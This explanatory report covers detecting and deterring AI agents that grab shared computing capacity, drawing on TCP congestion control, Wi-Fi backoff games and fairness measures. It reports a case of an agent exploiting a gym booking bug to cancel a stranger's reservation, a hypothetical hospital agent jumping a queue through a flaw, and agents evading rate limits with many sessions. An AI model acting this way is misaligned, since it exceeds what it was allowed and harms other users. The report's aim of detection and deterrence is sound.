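# Detecting and deterring greedy AI agents that compete for shared computational resources

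## Shared computing capacity and how programs take turns

An AI agent is a program, now usually run by a language model, that carries out tasks for someone and decides for itself when to use a computer, a network or an online service. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents with different principals often share limited capacity, which works as long as most of them wait, slow down or retry less often when demand is high. An agent that does not can finish its own work sooner by delaying the others. Network engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s, first in computers that ignore signs of overload when sending data over the internet, and later in Wi-Fi devices that skip their waiting time. Their methods are the starting point for detecting and deterring greedy AI agents.

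The bottleneck is the shared resource whose capacity runs out first. Congestion occurs when demand at the bottleneck exceeds its capacity. Yielding means using less of a resource, or waiting longer for it, because others need it.

A coding agent can meet several bottlenecks during one task. It sends its questions to a model interface, the online service through which a company sells access to a language model. The company sets a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a user may make in a given time, and refuses requests above it. When the whole service is overloaded, replies can slow down even for customers well below their caps. The agent may then put a long computation into a job queue, where overload means a longer wait. If the machines finish ten jobs an hour and twelve arrive, the queue grows by two jobs every hour until somebody submits less. Programs running side by side on one processor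 divide its time, so four equally demanding programs each run at about a quarter of full speed. If they also use up the memory, the operating system may shut some of them down. Test servers, which check each change to a piece of software, can also be overloaded. A test may then overrun its time limit and fail even though the code is sound, and a common response is to run the test again, which adds to the load.

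A website that receives too many requests slows down, then returns errors, and eventually stops responding. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention that crawlers (programs that download pages in bulk) took down some small code-hosting sites while competing to collect training data for language models. The crawlers did this by accident, but their traffic resembled a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines deliberately flood a server with requests.

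Overload follows a similar course in most of these systems. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, drew the general curve for a computer network. At first, the work done rises with the load. Past a point they call the knee, extra load adds little work and mostly lengthens the queues. Past a second point, the cliff, the queues overflow, the network starts losing traffic, and useful work can drop suddenly.

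Delay starts to climb well before a system reaches full load. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson and Karels (1988) take from queueing theory the rule that delay grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which the system can finish it. The formula gives 2 at 50 percent load, 10 at 90 percent, and 20 at 95 percent. An agent that raises a service's load from 90 to 95 percent therefore roughly doubles the delay for everyone, including itself, but only a small part of the total added delay falls on that agent.

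Willis and colleagues describe a case that fits many AI agents today. A large number of assistants, each working for a different user, share one rate-limited interface. Each can consume aggressively for its user or hold back to keep the interface available. If too many consume aggressively, throttling (the deliberate slowing or refusal of requests) increases delays for all of them. The assistants do not know one another and have no way to communicate to agree on a norm. They also decide too quickly and too often for users to approve each request, so a user can only set the general policy. The example motivates simulations of whether restraint survives in such groups. How a program should restrain itself is an older engineering question. It can wait longer before trying again or send requests at a lower rate.

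### Waiting a random time

The devices on a Wi-Fi network, called stations, share one radio channel. If two stations transmit at the same moment, their messages collide and usually neither gets through. A station that finds the channel busy therefore waits for a period called a backoff before it tries to transmit. *Thwarting Selfish Behavior in 802.11 WLANs* (Banchs, Ortin and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. The station draws a random whole number between 0 and CW − 1, where CW is the contention window and every number is equally likely. It counts down by one for each short time slot in which the channel is idle, pauses while another station transmits, and sends when the count reaches zero. If no acknowledgement comes back, the station assumes a collision, doubles its contention window up to a fixed maximum, and draws again. After a success, the window returns to its smallest value.

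The average wait is (CW − 1)/2 slots, which is 7.5 slots for a window of 16. The window doubles to 32 after one collision and to 64 after a second, raising the average wait to 15.5 and then 31.5 slots. Engineers call this method exponential backoff because the window grows by a constant factor with each failure.

Both the randomness and the doubling reduce repeat collisions. If two stations that collided each waited exactly eight slots, they would keep colliding. If both draw at random from 16 slots, they pick the same number one time in 16, and each further doubling halves that chance, to one in 32 and then one in 64. Larger windows also leave the channel idle more often, so a very large window is wasteful when few stations are active.

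The best window size depends on how many stations are competing. For stations that always have something to send and keep one fixed window, Banchs and colleagues give the best value as approximately n√(2Tₜ/Tₑ) − 1, where n is the number of stations, Tₜ is the duration of a transmission and Tₑ is the duration of an empty slot. If a transmission lasts fifty times as long as an empty slot, five stations should use a window of about 49 slots and ten stations about 99. A station running ordinary backoff doubles its window after a collision instead of calculating the best value. Doubling moves the window in the right direction because collisions are rough evidence that the channel is crowded.

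Jacobson and Karels argue that exponential backoff is the only scheme with any hope of working for a sender in a network of unknown layout, with an unknown and changing number of competitors. They leave out the proof and qualify the claim. Slower-growing backoffs can be stable if the number of senders is finite and they know the overall traffic, and even exponential backoff does not guarantee stability if the number of senders is infinite.

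Backoff shares the channel fairly only on average. A station that has just collided twice has an expected wait about four times as long as one that has just succeeded, and the difference may be pure luck. Each station also draws its own number without anyone else's approval. Raya, Aad and colleagues designed *DOMINO* to catch greedy Wi-Fi users, starting from the observation that Wi-Fi works properly only if stations respect the protocol.

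### Lowering the rate

A program that sends a steady stream of data or requests has to choose a rate, usually without knowing how much capacity there is or how many others are using it. Chiu and Jain, then engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, studied senders whose only feedback is whether the bottleneck is overloaded. They found that the best rule was additive increase and multiplicative decrease, in which every sender adds a constant amount to its rate while there is no overload and cuts its rate by a constant factor when there is.

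Suppose two senders share a link of capacity 10, and one uses 8 units while the other uses 2. Both add 1, which gives 9 and 3. The total of 12 overloads the link, so both halve their use, to 4.5 and 1.5. The gap between them falls from 6 to 3. If they continue, the link overloads again after three more increases.

| Step | First sender | Second sender | Total | Gap | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
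| Start | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Both add 1 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Both halve | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Both add 1, three times | 7.5 | 4.5 | 12 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Both halve | 3.75 | 2.25 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| Both add 1, three times | 6.75 | 5.25 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.98 |
| Both halve | 3.375 | 2.625 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

The last column gives an index that Chiu and Jain use, which is the square of the total rate divided by the product of the number of senders and the sum of their squared rates. It equals 1 when all shares are equal and 1/n when one of n senders has everything. Halving both senders' rates narrows the gap between them but keeps their ratio the same, so the index doesn't change. Adding the same amount to both rates keeps the gap the same but makes it smaller relative to the rates, so the index rises.

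Other combinations of rules don't even out the two senders' rates. If both senders added 1 and then, on overload, both subtracted 1, they would alternate indefinitely between rates of 8 and 2 and rates of 9 and 3. If both multiplied their rates to raise them as well as to lower them, the first sender's rate would always be four times the second's. The successful rule leaves some capacity unused, since after each halving the two senders together use only 6 of the 10 units and need two rounds to fill the link again.

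Chiu and Jain's result depends on the idealised assumption that all senders get the same signal at the same time and react before the next one goes out. On a real network, one sender may notice the overload and cut back while another does not, and their shares can then stay unequal for a long time. The arithmetic also assumes that both senders halve their rates.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

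In the mid-1980s the Berkeley Unix version of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, had no such rule. The internet then had about 10,000 users, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a short history from the US Department of Energy's research network. In October 1986 the internet suffered the first of a series of congestion collapses. Throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, two sites 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 to 40 bits per second.

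Van Jacobson of the laboratory and Michael Karels of the university found much of the cause in the senders' software. A TCP sender splits its data into packets and expects an acknowledgement for each. If none arrives before a timer runs out, the sender assumes the network has lost the packet and sends it again. Under load, queues lengthen and acknowledgements come late. The timer setting suggested in the TCP specification worked for loads up to about 30 percent of capacity. Above that, senders began to retransmit packets that were still on their way. The duplicates made the queues longer, which delayed more acknowledgements and set off more retransmissions. In one connection that Jacobson and Karels recorded, only 35 percent of the available bandwidth carried useful data, and the sender transmitted some data five times.

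The programmers had built TCP in what Jacobson and Karels call the obvious way. The network worked badly for everyone as a result, and this required no bad intent.

Their remedy changed the senders, not the network's equipment. They improved the retransmission timer by accounting for how much the delay varied as well as its average, and they made the wait before each repeated retransmission grow exponentially. A new connection began with what they called slow start, in which the sender put one packet in transit and then raised the limit by one for every acknowledgement, so the number in transit doubled with each round trip (1, 2, 4, 8). Each sender also adjusted the amount of data it kept in transit by additive increase and multiplicative decrease, adding about one packet per round trip and halving the amount after a timeout. Rules like this last one, which make a sender slow down when the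 network is overloaded, are called congestion control. Senders treated packet loss as the sign of overload because damage in transit accounted for well under 1 percent of packets on most paths, so a lost packet almost always meant a full queue somewhere.

Jacobson and Karels tested congestion avoidance with four pairs of machines, each transferring a megabyte over the same link, which could carry about 25 kilobytes per second. Without congestion avoidance, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5, the fourth got 0.5, and about 6 were wasted. With congestion avoidance, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the four transfers used the link's full capacity. The shares were still uneven, with two transfers getting 8 kilobytes per second and the other two 4.5. The slower two were sending to machines with older software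 that delayed acknowledgements. The delays made the senders transmit in bursts, which lose more packets.

So senders can prevent collapse by all behaving well and still get unequal shares. Jacobson and Karels say that only the gateways, the machines where streams of traffic meet, have enough information to control who gets what. Later engineers took up that idea in fair queueing, in which the bottleneck itself divides the capacity. The part of the remedy that senders carry out spread widely, and ESnet describes it as still in use. Since 1994, some versions of TCP have refined it by treating rising delay as an early warning, before any packet is lost, according to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*.

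### Refusals on the web

AI agents mostly encounter congestion through the replies they get from web servers and model interfaces. Every reply to a web request includes a three-digit status code. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the code "429 Too Many Requests" for a user who has exceeded a rate limit. The reply may include a Retry-After header, a labelled line that gives the time to wait before the next request, either in seconds or as a date. In the paper's example, a site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and sends the value 3600, meaning one hour. A related code, "503 Service Unavailable", is for when the server itself is short of capacity, whoever caused the shortage, and can carry the same header.

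This signal is more informative than a lost packet because the client learns how long to wait instead of having to guess. Nearly every part of it is optional, however. Nottingham and Fielding let each server decide how to identify a user and how to count requests. A server does not have to send 429, and during a flood it may do better to drop connections, because answering every excess request also takes resources.

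The client decides whether to obey the reply. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) is a draft standard for announcing limits in advance. It states that throttling does not prevent clients from issuing requests, and that servers should always have other ways to protect themselves. Whether an AI agent waits depends on the code that sends its requests. That code may be a library with backoff built in, or a loop the agent has just written that retries immediately.

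Their draft would let a server report a client's remaining quota before the client exceeds it, for instance 50 requests in the next 30 seconds. As of May 2026 the web had no standard way to do this, so sites used headers with similar names but different meanings. One site's "remaining" value might count seconds and another's milliseconds, so a client can innocently misjudge its allowance.

Even a client that reads the numbers correctly can cause trouble. Polli and colleagues describe a server that allows 10,000 requests per 1,000 seconds, an average of ten a second. A client with its whole quota unused and ten seconds left in the period could conclude that it may send a thousand a second. They also point out that if many clients receive the same return time, most of them will come back at that moment. This is herding, an overload caused by agents acting alike at the same time, even though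 none of them breaks a rule. In the draft, they suggest adding some random variation to the announced times, the same idea that keeps two Wi-Fi stations from colliding repeatedly.

### Yielding as a choice

In all of these systems, the user or the user's agent controls the software that implements the restraint. Whether an agent yields therefore depends partly on incentives. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has three terms for this situation.

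In a commons dilemma, many parties share a resource and each gains by taking more, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if everyone does so. The assistants on the rate-limited interface face this dilemma whenever a burst of extra requests helps the sender and slightly delays everyone else.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. It need not be good for anyone. If every other assistant is flooding the interface, one that starts to hold back may lose its place and barely shorten the delay, so everyone flooding it can be an equilibrium.

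In a repeated game, the same parties meet repeatedly and can base each choice on what they saw the others do earlier. They can penalize greed in one round during the next, and the prospect of that penalty can make yielding worthwhile for an agent that cares only about its own share.

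## What makes an agent greedy

An agent is greedy if a sharing rule exists, the agent breaks or games it, and doing so gains the agent capacity at others' expense. Some behaviour looks greedy but fails one of these three conditions, and an operator (whoever runs the bottleneck) who overlooks this will penalize the wrong agents.

A sharing rule sets when users may use a bottleneck or how much of it they may take. It can be a step in a technical standard (such as Wi-Fi backoff), a published rate limit, the order of a queue, or a single instruction for a client to come back in an hour. The definition of greedy has to include a sharing rule because all users of a congested bottleneck slow each other down, and a definition based only on slowing others would make them all greedy.

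An agent breaks a rule when, for example, it sends a request before its waiting time is over. It games a rule when it follows the wording but defeats the purpose, for instance by opening a second free account once the first reaches its limit. A definition of greed that left out gaming would be easy to evade, but including it requires someone to judge what the rule was for. A customer who buys two subscriptions from a company that openly sells them in any number is not gaming a rule.

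The gain matters because an agent that skips its backoff on an idle network takes nothing from anyone. Raya and colleagues accept that skipping the wait brings no substantial benefit on a Wi-Fi network with little traffic, so nobody needs to detect it. Breaking the rule can also bring no gain because others are breaking it too. If several Wi-Fi stations stop waiting, their messages may collide so often that none gets through. It still makes sense to call these stations greedy, and to judge each one's gain by what it would get if the others followed the rule.

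### Intent

Raya and colleagues include intent in their definition, in which a greedy station "deliberately misuses" the Wi-Fi protocol. That was reasonable in 2006, when somebody had to modify a network card's software to cheat. With a language model, the principal may have asked only for a finished task, the developer may have written nothing about waiting, and the model may have produced the greedy code while doing the task.

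coai's *Governing Dynamics*, a newsletter, relays a press story from August 2026 about a man in Melbourne who asked his agent to move him up a gym's waiting list. The agent found a bug in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation to make room, which the man had not asked for. The account is second-hand and short on detail. If it is accurate, all three conditions hold, since the waiting list had an order, the agent got around it, and a stranger lost a place. The man intended none of this, and it is hard to say what it would mean for the agent to have intended it.

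The definition of greed in this report does not require intent. An operator can see an agent's requests but not its motives, and another user loses their place whether or not the agent meant to take it. Requiring intent would also favour principals who deliberately avoid asking how their agents get results.

Intent still matters when deciding how to respond to a breach. If a principal ordered it, penalizing the principal makes sense. If the model devised it, the developer may need to change the model or its instructions. Willis and colleagues show one way to get evidence of intent before an agent runs. In their simulations, a user picks only a general attitude, such as "prosocial" or "opportunistic". The model writes a strategy in ordinary language and then translates it into code, so a person can read the strategy and reject it. They also assume that users who share information can name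 their model and the attitude they chose but not the strategy, because it is typically opaque even to the person deploying it. A principal can therefore choose a selfish attitude without knowing which rules the agent will break.

### Heavy use, faults, sabotage and herding

In *DOMINO*, Raya and colleagues detect greedy Wi-Fi stations mainly by testing whether each station follows the protocol, for example by checking how long it waits before sending. They argue that comparing how much data stations move does not work. A station streaming video naturally moves far more data than one carrying a phone call, and the operator could not allow for that unless every station declared which applications it was running. Even stations that try to send at equal rates can get very different throughput, because throughput depends on signal quality, hardware, drivers and packet size. One station with a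 poor signal can also slow the others to nearly its own speed.

One AI coding agent may send fifty times as many requests as another because it is working on a much larger program. As long as it stays within its limits and waits when told to, it is a heavy user but not a greedy one. An agent with modest total use may still be greedy if it gets its few requests through by ignoring every instruction to wait.

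Faults are harder to separate from greed. A program with a badly written retry loop may send the same request hundreds of times after a refusal. It breaks the rule about waiting and harms others, but often gains nothing, like the internet senders of 1986. A related problem occurs when agents sharing one access key each decide separately when to retry, because their retries can add to the load just when the interface is refusing requests. *HiveMind* (2026), a system for scheduling the requests of many agents, makes those decisions centrally.

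A faulty retry loop sometimes gains an agent extra resources, because the program that asks most often is the most likely to get a slot when one comes free. Its traffic then looks like a greedy agent's and does the same damage. To tell the two apart, an operator can check whether the agent retries only when it stands to gain. An agent that retries hard only when the queue is full, and stops once it has what it needs, is probably serving its task, while a loop that continues after the work is done is probably broken. Telling the owner also helps, since an owner has good reason to fix a fault that brings no benefit.

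A saboteur wants the service to fail and may not care whether it gets anything from it. Raya and colleagues exclude saboteurs and consider only stations that misbehave to raise their own throughput. However, greedy agents and saboteurs can use the same methods. A greedy Wi-Fi station can deliberately garble other stations' messages so that they double their contention windows and leave the channel free. This counts as greed because the station does it to gain capacity.

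*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports overloads caused by herding among language-model agents. Herding is not greed, because no agent breaks a rule. Penalizing individual agents for it would be unfair and probably useless, since each did what all the others did.

### Hard cases

Suppose a hospital's agent has an urgent scan to analyse and exploits a flaw in a shared job queue to get to the front. It meets all three conditions, so it is greedy in the sense used here, even if most people would approve. The word describes how the agent got its capacity, and a breach can be justified. A queue with an emergency lane would be better, because the agent could then go first without breaking a rule, though using the lane under a false claim of emergency would be gaming the rule.

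An agent that checks a website every second for a price change may be a nuisance and may even harm the site, but if the site has never published a limit, the agent has broken no rule and is not yet greedy. The operator can create a rule by announcing a limit or by refusing a request and giving a waiting time. If the agent keeps up the same pace after that, it is greedy.

One objection to this verdict is that any considerate person would have known to slow down. Unwritten customs can work as rules, and they can also loosen written ones. The coai newsletter describes a sports club whose booking software requires four names for a padel court. Members who have only three players type in a spouse's name, and everybody accepts it. An agent that did the same would be gaming the written rule while following the club's custom. It seems right to count customs as rules only where the agent or its principal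 could have learned of them, because otherwise the operator would be penalizing agents for breaking rules that nobody had told them about.

An agent that breaks the sharing rule for gain is greedy even if its principal told it to finish by any means necessary. The rule protects the other users, so one user cannot waive it for them. The instruction makes the principal more responsible for the result, but it does not break the rule on its own, since the agent might finish quickly by buying more capacity.

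### Fair between whom

Suppose a service allows each session 20 requests a minute, and an agent splits its work over fifty sessions. Every session stays within its limit, but the agent can send 1,000 requests a minute. The agent is evading the limit if its purpose is to share the service among customers, but has done nothing wrong if the limit exists only to stop any one session from overloading a machine. Whether the agent is greedy therefore depends on whether the service is supposed to be fair between sessions, between agents or between principals.

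TCP's congestion control tends to give connections through the same bottleneck roughly equal rates, which many network engineers treated as fair. In 2007 Bob Briscoe, of the telecoms company BT and University College London, called this idea dogma. In *Flow Rate Fairness*, he argues that a connection, or flow, is only a data transfer between two applications, whereas people expect fairness between people, companies and institutions. Equal rates per flow are like food rations that count as fair because all the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets. A user can take more capacity by opening more flows or keeping them open longer. File-sharing programs of the time did both while following TCP's rules.

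Briscoe illustrates the problem of judging fairness at a single moment with a refugee camp where bread arrives one loaf at a time. Everyone in the queue gets an equal piece of each loaf. The queue contains different people each time, except for one person who is always there. Nobody can tell from a single queue whether that person is needy or greedy, so a realistic idea of fairness has to account for what each person has already received. A bottleneck that divides its capacity equally at each moment does not track what each user has already received.

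Briscoe also thinks that rate is the wrong thing to divide among users. Equal rates do not bring equal benefits, because the value of each bit may differ by a factor of ten billion between a text message and a video. Equal rates also do not affect other users equally, because sending data over an uncongested link takes nothing from anyone. Briscoe would hold each user accountable for congestion volume, which is the user's rate multiplied by the fraction of traffic that the bottleneck cannot carry, added up over time.

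In Briscoe's example, two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that carries 450. The excess is 50 of the 500 kilobits sent each second, or 10 percent. Over half a second, the first user causes 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 kilobits of congestion and the second causes 15. A network can measure this congestion as the amount of each user's data that it drops or marks as having met congestion. Splitting traffic across several connections does not reduce the figure. If the second user opened three connections of 100 kilobits per second, each would cause 5 kilobits, and the total would still be 15.

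For a model interface, the nearest equivalent would be the number of requests a principal sends, multiplied by the fraction of requests the service is refusing at the time. A thousand requests would then add nothing to the total on a quiet night, when the service refuses none, but could add a great deal during an overload.

Briscoe's case for this measure rests on a 1997 result by the mathematician Frank Kelly. Under Kelly's assumptions, users' own choices lead to the highest total benefit if they all bear the cost of the congestion they cause. An internet provider could keep its flat monthly fee, rather than charge by the bit, and limit the congestion each customer may cause. In his longer draft of July 2007, Briscoe advises against charging for congestion directly.

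The main reply, *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* (Floyd and Allman, 2008), is presented as a separate viewpoint and not a rebuttal. Floyd and Allman argue that roughly equal rates per flow are an acceptable goal for ordinary traffic, though they do not claim that the goal is optimal. It needs little from the network's equipment and no new contracts between providers, it gives everyone a reasonable chance of some capacity, and it had worked for twenty years without frequent collapses or intolerable unfairness. Briscoe's scheme would need congestion marking in the network, enforcement near both ends of a connection, and new commercial terms. They also doubt that people want an internet on which "you get what you pay for", since users with more money could then leave the rest with too little capacity. It seems acceptable to them that someone online for ten hours a day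 gets the same rate, at roughly the same price, as someone online for ten minutes.

They concede that there was no agreement on what a flow is, or on whether several connections between the same two machines should count as one. Existing limits on the number of connections were piecemeal. The web standard of the time advised single-user programs to keep no more than two persistent connections to a server, and some operating systems capped file-sharing connections at five or ten.

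Engineers on mailing lists raised other points. Antonov (2007) objected in *why fair sharing?* that Briscoe looks only at costs, although internet providers maximize profit and so also care which customers bring in the most money. In the same discussion, Sergey Gorinsky argued that fairness should apply to the humans behind the traffic but that this would require a very different network, and Wroclawski (2007) recommended Briscoe's paper in reply. Cieslak (2008) suggested in *Does TCP Need an Overhaul?* that fairness was probably never a design goal of TCP.

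Commercial practice has since moved towards Briscoe's choice of unit, though not to congestion volume. Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) write in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* that Internet providers now limit each customer to the speed they pay for and keep customers' traffic apart. They suspect that competition between senders' congestion control rules no longer decides most shares. In all but 35 of the 4,133 speed-test transfers from June 2023 that had enough data to analyse, the application or the receiver limited the speed, or the transfer appeared to run over a cellular network, which already separates flows. They say such data cannot settle the question.

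For AI agents, Briscoe's argument about whom to be fair to is the stronger one. A principal can open sessions or start more agents with little effort, so a rule that is fair between sessions or agents favours whoever starts the most. Floyd and Allman's practical objection still applies, because an operator can share capacity between principals only if it knows which agents belong to whom. Principals also differ in size, and a company whose thousand employees each use one agent has a stronger claim to capacity than one person running a thousand agents. Briscoe would hold an organisation responsible for its total use and let it divide its allowance internally as it likes, as a university might do among its students.

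### Measuring unequal shares and harm

Chiu and Jain measured equality with Jain's fairness index. If two senders get 90 and 10 megabits per second, the index is (90 + 10)² / (2 × (90² + 10²)) = 10,000 / 16,400, or about 0.61. It is the same whichever sender gets the 90. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) argue in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* that this is a serious defect. They wanted a test for whether a company may introduce a new congestion control method on the internet. Such a test should reject a method that takes most of the capacity but accept one that leaves most of it to everyone else.

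One proposed measure is harm, which is how much worse an existing user does once a newcomer arrives. Let x be the user's performance alone and y the user's performance alongside the newcomer. Where more is better, as with throughput, harm is (x − y)/x. Where less is better, as with delay, it is (y − x)/y. Both run from 0 for no harm to 1 for the greatest possible harm. In the proposal's example, Alice is on a video call when Charlie starts a large file transfer. Alice's throughput falls from 15 to 10 megabits per second, a harm of 0.33, and her delay rises from 40 to 50 milliseconds, a harm of 0.2.

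The two measures give different pictures of the same 100-megabit link:

| Situation | Existing user gets | Newcomer gets | Jain's index | Throughput harm to existing user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want everything and split it equally | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Both want everything and the newcomer holds back | 90 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Both want everything and the newcomer dominates | 10 | 90 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
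| Existing user only wants 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the newcomer uses nine times as much as the existing user and harms nobody. *Slowdown as a metric for congestion control fairness* (2023) similarly finds that unequal rates do not in themselves slow users down. In the first row, even an equal split does harm, so a harm score should count against anyone only above a threshold.

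Ware and colleagues consider three thresholds. The first would let a newcomer do as much harm as the worst existing traffic does. They reject it because one destructive program, however rare, would then justify equal harm by every newcomer. The second, stricter threshold would allow only as much harm as the established method would do with the same workload. They reject this too, because it would preserve existing imbalances. If large transfers currently get 75 percent of a link and small ones 25 percent, small transfers using a new method could never get more than 25 percent. They prefer a symmetric threshold, under which the newcomer may do as much harm as the existing user would either suffer from, or inflict on, a sender using the established method with the newcomer's workload. A small transfer could then do up to 0.75 of harm to a large one. They regard the proposal as unfinished.

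The stricter comparison seems better suited to recognizing greed because it holds the job constant and changes only the behaviour. Suppose an assistant normally gets replies from a model interface in 2 seconds. A new agent that waits when told to would raise that to 2.5 seconds, a harm of 0.2. If the new agent ignores refusals and the delay rises to 8 seconds, the harm is 0.75. The difference of 0.55 comes from breaking the rule, and the remaining 0.2 is the ordinary effect of sharing with one more user.

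An operator can compute Jain's index from current shares alone. To measure harm, the operator must also know how each user would have done without the newcomer, and the comparison above requires knowing what a well-behaved agent would have done with the same job. Finding out either usually takes controlled tests. Philip, Seshan and colleagues propose audits for a household version of the problem in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, where a parent's video call may drop because someone else is installing a software update.

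## Why it pays to stop yielding

How much an agent gains by refusing to yield depends on how the bottleneck divides its capacity and on what the other users do. On a Wi-Fi network, a station that waits less before sending almost always gains, even though all the stations lose if they all do it. On the internet, the gain from a more aggressive sending rule can shrink as other senders adopt it. Whether selfish senders ruin the network depends on details such as how they recover lost packets.

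### The Wi-Fi game

Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues (2005), in *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks*, model cheating on Wi-Fi, which belongs to the CSMA/CA family of protocols, as a game. The players are cheating stations, each trying to maximize its own throughput. Each picks a contention window W once, at the same time as the others, and keeps it even after a collision, when an honest station would double it. The analysis assumes that every station always has something to send and can hear all the others.

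A station with window W waits (W − 1)/2 slots on average and then uses one slot to send, so it sends once in every (W + 1)/2 slots. Its chance of sending in any given slot is therefore

τ = 2/(W + 1).

A station with a window of 31 has a one in 16 chance of sending in a given slot, while a station with a window of 1 never waits and sends in every slot.

A station succeeds in a slot if it sends and nobody else does. The chance of that is its own τ multiplied by (1 − τ) for each of the other stations. Throughput also depends on how long the slots last, because a transmission or a collision takes much longer than an empty slot. Čagalj and colleagues write a station's throughput as

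r = c₁τ/(c₂τ + c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on the message length, the slot durations and what the other stations do. The slope of this curve is c₁c₃/(c₂τ + c₃)². It is positive unless c₁ is zero, which happens only when another station sends in every slot. In every other case, a station gains by shrinking its window. A simulation of 20 stations with one cheater agreed with the formula. The cheater's throughput rose steadily as its window shrank, at the expense of the other 19.

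If every station has a window above 1, any one of them could gain by shrinking its window, so every Nash equilibrium must include at least one station with a window of 1. That station sends in every slot, so the others get nothing whatever window they choose and cannot gain by changing.

This leaves two families of equilibria. In the first, exactly one station has a window of 1, and it gets all the throughput. In the second, two or more stations have a window of 1, so every transmission collides and no station gets any throughput. None of them can do better by changing only its own window, because at least one other station still transmits in every slot.

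With C cheaters and a largest possible window of M, there are M^C − (M − 1)^C equilibria. Two cheaters with windows of up to 32 have 32² − 31² = 63 equilibria. One station gets the whole channel in 62 of them, and in the other both send constantly and the channel collapses. Čagalj and colleagues still consider collapse the most likely outcome when there are several cheaters, because each wants as much of the channel as possible. This is reasonable in a game played once, because a station that chooses a window of 1 gets the whole channel if no other station chose 1 and loses nothing if another did.

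All the stations would do better with a larger window. If they all use the same window, total throughput peaks at one size, where no station can get more without another getting less. That size is larger than 1, so each station could gain by shrinking its own window, and the efficient choice is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The prospect of collapse gives cheaters a reason to cooperate, but Čagalj and colleagues think explicit agreements between stations are impractical. They show that a suitable penalty can make the efficient window an equilibrium in a repeated game.

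Cheating takes little effort. Banchs and colleagues point out that a later version of the Wi-Fi standard lets users change the contention window, the fixed wait before backoff starts, and how long a station may keep sending once it has the channel, all with simple commands.

### Ten stations

Suppose ten stations all keep a window of 31. Each sends in one slot out of 16, and its chance of success per slot is 1/16 × (15/16)⁹, or about 0.035. If one station moves to a window of 7, it sends in one slot out of four, and its chance rises to 1/4 × (15/16)⁹, or about 0.14. The chance for each of the others falls to about 0.028. If all ten move to 7, each has a chance of 1/4 × (3/4)⁹, or about 0.019, which is little more than half its original chance.

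The move multiplies a station's own chance by four, whatever the others do. It also cuts every other station's chance by 20 percent, because the channel is now free of the first station's messages in 12 slots out of 16 instead of 15. A station that moves alone keeps the whole fourfold gain, but when all ten move, each also takes nine successive 20 percent cuts, which leaves its chance at 4 × 0.8⁹, or about 54 percent, of the original.

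The chance per slot understates the damage because collisions last longer than empty slots. The table also gives the share of time the channel spends successfully carrying each station's messages, assuming a transmission or collision lasts fifty times as long as an empty slot.

| Windows | Chance per slot, station that moves first | Chance per slot, each other station | Time share, station that moves first | Time share, each other station | Total useful time |
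|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 31 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 72% |
| One at 7, nine at 31 | 0.140 | 0.028 | 23.8% | 4.8% | 67% |
| All at 7 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20% |
| One at 1, nine at 31 | 0.559 | 0 | 56% | 0% | 56% |
| All at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the first station has moved to 7, a second station that follows raises its own chance from 0.028 to 0.112. Even the last station has an incentive to move. If the other nine are at 7 and it is still at 31, its chance is about 0.005 per slot, and joining them raises that to 0.019, although all ten are then worse off than when they started.

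With these slot lengths, the efficient window for ten stations is about 99, which gives each station 8.4 percent of the time. If one station drops its window to 7 while the others stay at 99, it gets 54 percent, more than six times its earlier share. The gain is smaller when the others use smaller windows. If all ten start at 31, a station that drops to 7 roughly triples its share.

### Selfish tuning of TCP

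An internet sender can be selfish by changing how it reacts to congestion. Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) asked in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* whether the network would still work well if every sender tuned its congestion control to maximize its own throughput. In their game, a sender chooses how fast to raise its rate while its packets get through and how far to cut it after a loss. They used analysis and simulation to find the Nash equilibria and looked at how efficiently the network ran in each.

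The result depended on how senders recover from losses. The equilibria were reasonably efficient with Reno, an older version of TCP, and drop-tail queues, which drop new packets only when they are full. They were very inefficient with SACK, a newer method in which the receiver reports exactly which packets have arrived, so the sender can resend only the missing ones. Replacing the drop-tail queues with RED queues, which start dropping packets at random before they are full, did not solve the problem.

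The likely reason is that a Reno sender loses a lot of time when it overfills a queue. *Issues of TCP with SACK* describes how a Reno sender that loses several packets at once waits for its retransmission timer to run out and then goes back to slow start. A standard sender with 32 packets in transit would restart at one, need four round trips to double its way up to 16, and then need sixteen more to get back to 32. A sender that pushes too hard spends much of its time recovering, so it does best with moderate settings. With SACK, it can replace several lost packets without stopping, so pushing hard slows it down less, and much of the harm falls on everyone else who uses the queue.

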